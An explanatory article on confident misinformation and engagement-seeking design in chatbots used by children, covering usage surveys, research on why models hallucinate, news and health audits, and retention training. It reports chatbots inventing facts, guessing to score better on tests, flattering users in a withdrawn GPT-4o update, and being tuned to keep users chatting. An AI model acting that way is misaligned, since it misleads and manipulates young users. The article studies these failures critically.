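# Confident misinformation and engagement-seeking design in chatbots used by children and teenagers

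## What the chatbots are and how many young people use them

A generative chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language and writes each reply with a language model instead of choosing it from a stored list. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in 2022, is the best known. Most American teenagers now use such programs, and so do many children younger than the makers' official minimum age. Chatbots can give these users false answers in the same assured tone as true ones, and many chatbots work in ways that keep a conversation going. (Minors are people under 18: children up to the age of 12 and teenagers from 13 to 17, though some studies divide them differently.)

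An invented example shows both problems. An eleven-year-old girl is writing a page for school about the old iron bridge in her town, and she asks a chatbot who built it. It replies that an engineer named Thomas Harlow finished the bridge in 1847 and paid for the last arch himself. In fact, the town council built the bridge in 1903 and Harlow never existed, but nothing in the reply suggests any doubt. The chatbot then praises her choice of topic and offers to tell her about the ghost that people have seen there at night. She types yes, and a conversation that could have ended after one answer continues. She also includes Harlow in her homework.

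### What a language model does

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Engineers train the model by running it on an enormous body of writing and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. They then train it further to produce replies that human raters, or other models standing in for them, score highly. This later training makes the model answer questions politely instead of just continuing the text. Many products also let the model search the web or work through a problem in writing before it answers. Even so, fluent writing is poor evidence that a reply is true, because the same process also produces fluent mistakes.

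Most children used other kinds of AI long before generative AI. Robb, in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a presentation of research by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, distinguishes generative AI from "traditional" AI, which recognises patterns, makes predictions or sorts information. TikTok's recommendation feeds, autocorrect and face-detecting photo filters are all traditional AI. They select what a child sees or correct what she types, but they do not answer her questions.

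The chatbot's claim about Thomas Harlow is a hallucination, the usual term for a fluent statement by a language model that is false or made up. Its assured wording is a matter of calibration, the match between how sure a source sounds, or says it is, and how often it is right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten such days. A chatbot that names Harlow as confidently as it names the capital of France is badly calibrated, at least in its wording. If the girl had written that the Romans built the bridge and the chatbot had agreed, that would have been sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

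Engagement is how much people use a product, which companies track using measures such as messages sent, session length and return visits. Engagement-seeking design is any feature or trained behaviour that makes a user more likely to continue or come back, whether or not the maker intended that effect. The definition includes unintended effects because a chatbot's offer at the end of a reply may be a deliberate device, a by-product of training, or simply helpful.

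Whether the girl believes Harlow also depends on her. Psychologists call a child's choice of whom to believe selective trust, and children base it on cues such as whether a speaker has been right before. If she believes the chatbot more than its accuracy warrants, she overtrusts it.

### Assistants, companions, search summaries and toys

General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, handle many kinds of tasks. People typically use them to get something done and may leave once they have a good answer. Companion chatbots, such as Replika or those on Character.AI, play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Their product is the conversation itself, so a reply that ends it is close to a failure of the service. Factual errors therefore probably matter more with assistants, and engagement-seeking design more with companions.

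In practice the categories overlap, because users decide what to use a chatbot for. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026) that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his grade average would survive. He was using an assistant for comfort, and also asking it for a prediction it had very little basis to make.

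Children can encounter AI summaries in search results without choosing to use AI. When a child types a question into Google, a paragraph written by a language model appears above the links. It can be as confidently wrong as a chatbot's reply, but there is less opportunity for a long conversation. The British online-safety charity Internet Matters (2025) describes how generative AI has also spread into search engines, games, social media and creative tools that children already use every day. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), a summary of research by the British communications regulator, reports that many children did not appear to distinguish one AI tool from another.

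Talking toys are plush animals or small robots with a chatbot inside. A microphone picks up the child's speech, software turns it into text and passes it to a language model, and a loudspeaker plays the reply. Children who cannot yet read can use these toys. Because the replies are spoken, the child has no text to reread or links to follow, and a parent in the next room may never learn what the toy said.

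### How many young people use them

The best-documented figures for American teenagers come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. They found that 64% said they used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. The most common uses were searching for information (57%), getting help with schoolwork (54%), and fun or entertainment (47%). Far fewer had used a chatbot for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

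Teenagers differ in how much they use chatbots for schoolwork. One in ten told McClain and colleagues that chatbots helped with all or most of their schoolwork, while 21% said some of it and 23% said a little. Parents underestimate how many teenagers use chatbots, as only about half thought that their own teenager did.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) includes younger children. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. It found that 86% had used AI and 24% used it every day. AI summaries in search results were the most common form (75%), ahead of chatbots (67%). Chatbot use rose with age, from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17. Respondents most often named ChatGPT as their main tool (40%), followed by Google's AI products (24%).

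The teenage figures in that survey are somewhat higher than Pew's. The gap may be due to half a year of growth or to the wording, since Common Sense Media asked whether children had *ever* used a chatbot. Both organisations reached their respondents through parents on standing survey panels. In the Common Sense Media survey, only about 4% of the people originally approached remained after all the stages of recruitment and response. Weighting corrects for age, region or parents' education, but it cannot fully correct for differences between families that nobody measured.

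A later survey from the same organisation, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), covered 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 and was published in October. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, compared with 58% in the March survey. The two results are compatible because the October survey was about free time, and many younger children use AI at school. In March, 47% of the AI users aged 9 to 12 said they used it on a school computer or tablet. In the October survey, 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used these programs, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

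Estimates of emotional use vary much more. Pew found that 12% of teenagers had sought emotional support from a chatbot. In the March survey, 37% of AI users, or about a third of all the children, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with an AI. The JED Foundation, an American mental-health organisation, surveyed 5,500 school students aged 9 to 17. NPR reports that nearly two-thirds of them use chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or when they feel stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Some of this variation must come from differences in the questions. A 17-year-old in Massachusetts told NPR that she asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she has too much to do. She could truthfully tell JED that she uses it when overwhelmed and tell Pew that she has never sought emotional support from it. The JED figure is best read as the share who use a chatbot at difficult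 moments, for any kind of help.

Survey estimates also conflict for companion chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that about half of Americans aged 13 to 17 use them regularly. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's figure of 16% for casual conversation unless many respondents interpreted "companion" broadly.

British figures are a little lower overall. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) draws on online and face-to-face interviews with 3,426 children aged 8 to 17, held between November 2025 and February 2026. Of these children, 56% had used AI for at least one activity, including 66% of those aged 16 and 17. Among the users, 11% had treated it as someone to talk to or "as a friend", or about 6% of all the children.

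Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used tracking software, rather than children's recall, to measure what 701 British children aged 8 to 14 did on their phones, tablets or computers. Each child was tracked for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. In that time, 55% opened a standalone AI service at least once, including 40% of those aged 8 and 9. ChatGPT reached 33% of the children overall, with 16% using it at ages 8 and 9, 35% at 10 to 12, and 48% at 13 and 14. The figures are inflated by counting visits of barely more than a second, but lowered by leaving out school devices, search summaries and the chatbot inside Snapchat.

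In the tracking data, the time children spent with these services varied widely. The average ChatGPT user opened it 45 times in the month and spent an hour and three minutes on it. The heaviest quarter of users spent nearly four hours and the lightest quarter less than a minute. Only 2% of the children visited Character.AI, and 2% visited PolyBuzz, a similar service, but they spent longer there, averaging almost three hours in the month on Character.AI and over two on PolyBuzz. One 13-year-old girl opened PolyBuzz 32 times in a single day, for a total of an hour and 38 minutes, and used it on 24 of the 28 days. Because 2% of this sample is only about 14 children, the averages for these two services are uncertain. They do fit the expectation that companion chatbots have fewer users who spend more time on them, and they suggest that reach alone is not enough to judge a product's importance.

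### Why minors may differ from adults

Most of the worry about young users rests on the idea that they are more exposed to these problems than adults. The reasons for thinking so are plausible, but they are hypotheses, and each could be weak or wrong.

The simplest explanation is that minors miss more errors because they have less background knowledge. The girl with the bridge has nothing to check Harlow against, whereas an older neighbour might remember the date on the plaque. If so, the disadvantage depends on the topic. A minor who knows a subject well should catch errors in it, and an adult asking about an unfamiliar illness is in much the same position as the girl.

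Children are also still learning that a confident speaker can be wrong, that some sources have a stake in the answer, and that a second opinion is worth the trouble. Younger teenagers trust AI companions more than older ones do, according to a Common Sense Media summary republished by CHC, an American children's health organisation. This is consistent with judgement of sources improving with age, although the comparison covers only teenagers.

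Children also readily treat machines as social beings. Young children give their toys names, moods and opinions, and a toy or character that answers back encourages this. A child who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may find it rude to doubt what it says or unkind to leave. Children may differ from adults only in degree, since some adults in the 1960s confided in ELIZA, a program that did little more than turn their own sentences back into questions.

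According to audience figures cited by Ofcom, 60% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited ChatGPT in November 2025, compared with 31% of adults. Teenagers who use a chatbot every week have more chances to catch its mistakes, and some may be better than their parents at judging its answers, but they also have more chances to form a habit. Researchers would need to compare minors and adults who use the same chatbot and see the same errors to learn which effect is larger, because studies of adults alone cannot show this.

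## Why chatbots state errors with confidence, and how often

There are many real cases like that of Thomas Harlow, the invented bridge-builder. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. It answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. The university and the field were right, but the real title was *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* and the year was 2001.

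Kalai and colleagues, three from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech, argue that a language model's initial training produces these errors, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests score a guess above "I don't know".

### Rare facts leave little to learn from

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a text. The sentences in the training text aren't labelled as true or false, so the model learns only which sentences are likely. This is enough for spelling, which follows patterns that recur throughout the text, and large models rarely misspell words, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares the problem to labelling pet photographs. A program trained on millions of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" learns to tell cats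 from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, the program would keep making mistakes however advanced it was, because nothing in a photograph reveals a birthday.

The builder of a small town's bridge is a fact of the same kind. It may appear on one local-history page or nowhere in the training text, which contains thousands of sentences about who built other bridges. The model can learn from those sentences that the answer should be an engineer with a plausible name and a nineteenth-century date, but not which engineer or which date. When the girl asks, the model assigns a small probability to each of many names, and the program picks one of the more likely ones.

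Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing statements and sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements about people's birthdays. Half of them are true and come from the training text, and the rest are a random selection of false ones. Any language model can sort the pile: accept every statement to which it gives a probability above some threshold, and reject the others. With a threshold of 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, they prove that

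*error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ*

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of real text.

The proof adds together two kinds of sorting mistake. Suppose the model accepts a tenth of all false statements. Each accepted statement has a probability above the threshold, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. Suppose it also rejects true statements that make up a fifth of real text. A calibrated model must then give about a fifth of its probability to all the statements it rejects, true and false. The true ones have tiny probabilities and are too few to use up that fifth, so most of it goes to false statements. The total error rate in writing is therefore at least about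 30%, which is twice the average sorting error of 15%, less the two corrections.

For birthdays both corrections are small. One is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The other, δ, is small because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down, and pretraining favours any change that improves predictions. If the text holds no clue to a birthday, sorting right dates from wrong ones is guesswork, with an error rate near one half, and the formula gives an error rate near 100% in writing.

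To estimate how many facts are this hard to get right, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about one in five. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often. By the same reasoning, a chatbot should be much more reliable for homework on photosynthesis than for homework on the history of one small bridge.

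The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and models can repeat them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. Their proof therefore explains how a model invents things, but explains little about how it picks up common myths. An earlier version of the theory defined a "fact" as whatever the source texts contain. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that under this definition a model trained on Wikipedia would not be hallucinating if it copied one of Wikipedia's mistakes, but would be if it wrote a true sentence missing from Wikipedia.

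Chatbots also make errors that don't involve rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters, and a related model that spells the word out before answering gets it right. Models can also make mistakes on questions unlike anything in their training text, and training them to be warm or agreeable can add more.

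### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

A program that never hallucinates would be easy to build. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant could in principle teach it to admit ignorance too. They think this training only partly succeeds, because of how AI developers score their tests.

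Most of these tests are scored like a school exam without negative marking. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average, against 0 for abstaining, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that sometimes answers "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess earns an average of 0.25 − (0.75 × 3) = −2 points, so abstaining is better.

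| Chance that the guess is right | Average score if errors cost nothing | If an error costs 1 point | If an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in a test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Answering then improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. A threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers for the same reason. Of the ten prominent AI tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower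 than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model scores two points higher if only right answers count. If each error subtracts one point, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had described the ideal as many right answers with few wrong ones, but counting only right answers ignores how many are wrong.

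The argument about scoring is mathematically strong but less complete as an explanation of what causes the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but they do not train two models under different marking schemes to see how much the marking matters. OpenAI grants that tests "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues also write that only a change to the field's main tests can solve the problem. OpenAI's own comparison suggests otherwise, because a company that gave up two points of accuracy had already cut its errors by about two-thirds.

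Chatbots in everyday use have also moved from declining questions to answering them. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that neither declined nor repeated it rose from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise reports that the changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but led them to spread more falsehoods on others. NewsGuard attributes the increase in false answers mainly to web search, which gave the chatbots access to unreliable pages that they treated as credible. This differs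 from guessing at a fact the model has only partly learned, but the user still gets a false answer where the chatbot would once have declined.

Web search helps with rare facts, since a chatbot may find the one page that names the bridge's builder. But Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't fix the scoring problem, because when the chatbot finds nothing useful, guessing still scores higher than admitting it doesn't know.

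### The model's probability, the wording and the reader's impression

The probability a model computes for an answer, the certainty of the answer's wording, and the reader's confidence in it are three different things that are easy to confuse. In the bridge example, the model might give "Thomas Harlow" a probability of 5%. The reply would still read "Thomas Harlow finished the bridge in 1847", and the girl might be almost sure that it was right. Ordinary products don't show her the probability.

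The probability a model assigns to an answer is often informative. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements showing that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after the later training that made it an assistant.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches readers. They showed 301 adults in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and, in most cases, its explanation. Some participants saw exam-style multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal probability,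 which the researchers recorded separately.

One measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones was how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance alone would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities did this 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% or 60% for the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. Much of the information about likely mistakes in the models' probabilities did not reach readers through the explanations.

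In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the certainty and length of the explanations. Each explanation opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and each of these types came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the third version gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. Readers trusted an answer less when it began with doubt. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. The added text did not help them spot errors. They scored 54% at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference too small to mean much.

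The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In those cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and the experiment gave them no other source to consult. In 82% of all responses, they chose the same answer as the model.

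All the participants were adults, with a median age of 34, and the models are now several generations old. The researchers also chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Overtrust would probably look smaller on everyday questions, which chatbots answer correctly more often. Like the participants, children lack background knowledge on many subjects, but experiments with pupils are needed to show whether they notice errors.

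In the second experiment, the expression of doubt always came at the start, but real products can put it much later in the answer. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim actually came from a fake *Le Point* video that Russian state media and pro-Russian websites had spread. Meta AI did say that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end, so someone who read only the first two paragraphs would have seen the false claim without the warning.

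### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that separates wrong answers from refusals. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. Among the leading models the firm tested in October and November 2026, the rate ranged from 4% to 59%. In one of the firm's April rankings, the lowest rate had been 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

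A rate of 59% means that a model gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not to 59% of all questions. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, a model with a rate of 59% gives about 18 wrong answers and declines about 12, while one with a rate of 4% gives about 1 wrong answer and declines 29. An answer from the first model has about a one-in-five chance of being false (18 out of 88 answers), compared with about one in seventy for the second. The gap shrinks on easier questions. If both models answered 95 of the 100 correctly, the first would give about 3 wrong answers and the second almost none.

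A low rate does not mean that a model can answer many questions, either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in a September 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis. A model can get a rate this low by declining almost every question it cannot answer. That may be easier for small models, according to OpenAI, because a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in the language, while one with some knowledge has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

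Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the same ranking, at 67%, compared with a high of 57% in April. It scored 43 overall on an index that, according to Artificial Analysis, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and equals 0 when there are as many wrong answers as right ones. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer about 9%. It would then have given a wrong answer, rather than declining, on nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right.

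These percentages show how models compare on a demanding test, but they do not predict how many mistakes a pupil will encounter in an evening's homework.

### What audits of news answers found

Audits of real products come closer to ordinary use. The largest on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC. It involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, and covered ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Radiodays Europe, a radio-industry conference, says the audit used a set of 30 core news questions. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

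The EBU-BBC report found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. An issue could be a missing source or missing context, so the trade site Journalism.co.uk overstated the finding in its headline, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20% of answers, which is the figure closest to a hallucination rate. Poor sourcing was more common, at 31%. Gemini accounted for a large part of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants.

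A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside the study lists an "over-confident tone" as a failing separate from factual error. The study dates from October 2025, and companies have since replaced the models. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the same 45% in July 2026, which suggests that no newer edition of the study had appeared by then.

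NewsGuard's audits are more recent but narrower. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven leading chatbots, tested on ten false claims in January 2026, repeated them more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard ran a similar test in May, but only registered readers can see the full results. Rates differ widely between products. Euronews (2025) reports that in the August 2025 round, falsehoods appeared in 10% of Claude's answers, 17% of Gemini's and 40% of ChatGPT's, while Perplexity's rate rose from zero in 2024 to 46%. The topic also matters. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* says that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53% of the time.

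NPR and NewsGuard ran the test behind the Meta AI example in mid-July 2026. It is the most informative of the recent news audits because it includes a comparison with ordinary search. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the United States. An answer counted as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

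The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six said the premise was false. NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a false story at all. Chatbots failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results, which counted as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood.

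The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. This matters for children because more of them had encountered AI in search summaries than in chatbots, according to the Common Sense Media survey. NPR also cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation.

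These percentages don't measure how often ordinary answers are false. NewsGuard deliberately chooses questions that have a convincing wrong answer on the internet. A Google spokesperson told NPR that such queries are "rare" and unlike normal use. That is a fair objection to using the percentages as overall error rates, but it is also natural to ask a chatbot about a rumour. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reports that several models gave it misinformation about fake images and other false claims circulating online. Some did so even after the charity had published articles on the subject, so a correct account on the web does not guarantee a correct reply.

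All of these audits concern news, and their questions came from journalists and professional fact-checkers. None was designed to imitate a child or a teenager. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error* reports that 15% of people under 25 get news from AI assistants, compared with 7% of all online news consumers, but the under-25 group consists largely of adults.

### Answers to young people's health questions

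Health audits tend to have the same limitation. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, a 2026 study of answers for young adults, reports that earlier work typically tested a single system with questions written by physicians, or used a purpose-built chatbot. In one such test it cites, half of ChatGPT's answers were completely or almost completely correct. The average score was lower than the median, a sign that a few answers were badly wrong.

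For *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025) invented ten young people aged 10 to 15 who asked about eating, weight or appearance. Some were curious, such as one whose friends were dieting. Others were upset by a remark about their weight, and two showed signs of an eating disorder and wanted to lose weight quickly and secretly. The researchers wrote the scripts at about the reading level of a nine- or ten-year-old and asked people with experience of eating disorders to help. They ran each script once on ChatGPT and once on Claude, producing 20 conversations to analyse.

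The replies were friendly and followed a formula of an answer, a list of instructions and a closing summary. When a persona pressed for quick weight loss, the chatbots discouraged drastic measures and recommended talking to a trusted adult or a health professional. But they did not ask for more information about the child or direct any persona to a regulated source such as Britain's National Health Service. Advice that began with health often returned to weight. ChatGPT told one of the curious personas that drinking water "can help prevent unnecessary snacking" and that exercise would help with weight loss.

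Most of that advice is common guidance for adults and isn't false in the way that Thomas Harlow is. The fault lies in giving it with the same assurance to a ten-year-old or to someone who may already be starving herself. A test that marks each statement as true or false would miss this. Sheen and colleagues did not try to count errors, so their study gives no accuracy rate, and it used free models from December 2023 and January 2024. The study is good evidence that chatbots can make this kind of mistake with minors, but weak evidence of how often current ones do.

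Measuring how accurately chatbots answer children would require a large sample of questions that children really ask, in their own words. The accuracy rate could be lower or higher than the rates for adults. Much schoolwork concerns facts that appear thousands of times in the training text, and the theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts few errors on such facts. But children also ask about their own town, a little-known footballer or last week's rumour, and they may build a mistaken assumption into the question, as NPR deliberately did in half of its test.

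## How training and product design lengthen conversations

The chatbot that invented Thomas Harlow also offered the girl a ghost story, and when she said yes, a single question became a conversation. Training can produce such offers. If a company trains a model on users' ratings, or on records of who kept chatting, the model learns whatever raises those figures, including habits that nobody at the company planned. Product design can also lengthen conversations, when someone writes such offers into the chatbot's standing instructions or adds streaks and notifications. The girl sees the same offer whether it came from training or design, but the company can switch off a feature, while it has to notice a trained habit before it can remove it.

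### How users' reactions become training

A company cannot pay people to judge every reply its chatbot might give, so engineers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements. They start with past replies and a record of how users reacted, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating, another message or a return visit. The reward model takes a conversation and a reply and produces a score. The engineers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high scores to the replies that drew good reactions. The model can then score replies that no user has seen.

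The simplest use of these scores is filtering, in which the chatbot drafts several replies and the product shows the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the chatbot writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. After enough rounds, the chatbot writes the highly rated kind of reply without any filter.

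Suppose users answered 40% of replies that ended with a plain fact and 60% of those that ended with an offer. A reward model trained to predict whether the user will answer gives the offer a higher score, so the chatbot offers to tell the girl about the ghost. The score is the same whether the story helps with her homework or stops her finishing it, because the record includes only her "yes". An invented detail about Harlow could score well for the same reason.

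Companies can combine several signals in training. OpenAI's include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The chatbot's behaviour depends on how much weight the company gives each signal.

### Chai's experiment with retention

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), Chai Research gave an early and unusually open account of training chatbots to raise retention, the share of users who come back. The company's app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

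Researchers further trained GPT-J, an open model that is small by today's standards, on novels because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained reward models on conversations from a chatbot app. One predicted whether the user would keep writing, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply rather than request another, and a third predicted both together. At each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

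The company tested the three versions on separate groups of new users for thirty days and compared those groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in messages per conversation | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

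These are relative changes. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version raised that to about 130.

Filtering out replies that users would have rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back more people than filtering for replies that kept them writing. Longer conversations and returning users are therefore different goals, and a company that trains for one may get less of the other than it expects. A possible benign explanation is that people came back because the replies were better.

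Irvine and colleagues assume that people who chat longer and return are enjoying themselves. They can't test this, because every outcome they report is a measure of use or a user's rating. Their paper is also a company's report on its own product, and a few figures in it are still placeholders. Still, it shows that the method requires little. The reward model in the thirty-day test was about a fiftieth of the size of the chatbot, its labels came free from users' behaviour, and the chatbot itself was unchanged.

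### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided to change the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

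The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory, which carries information between conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases.

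OpenAI's checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

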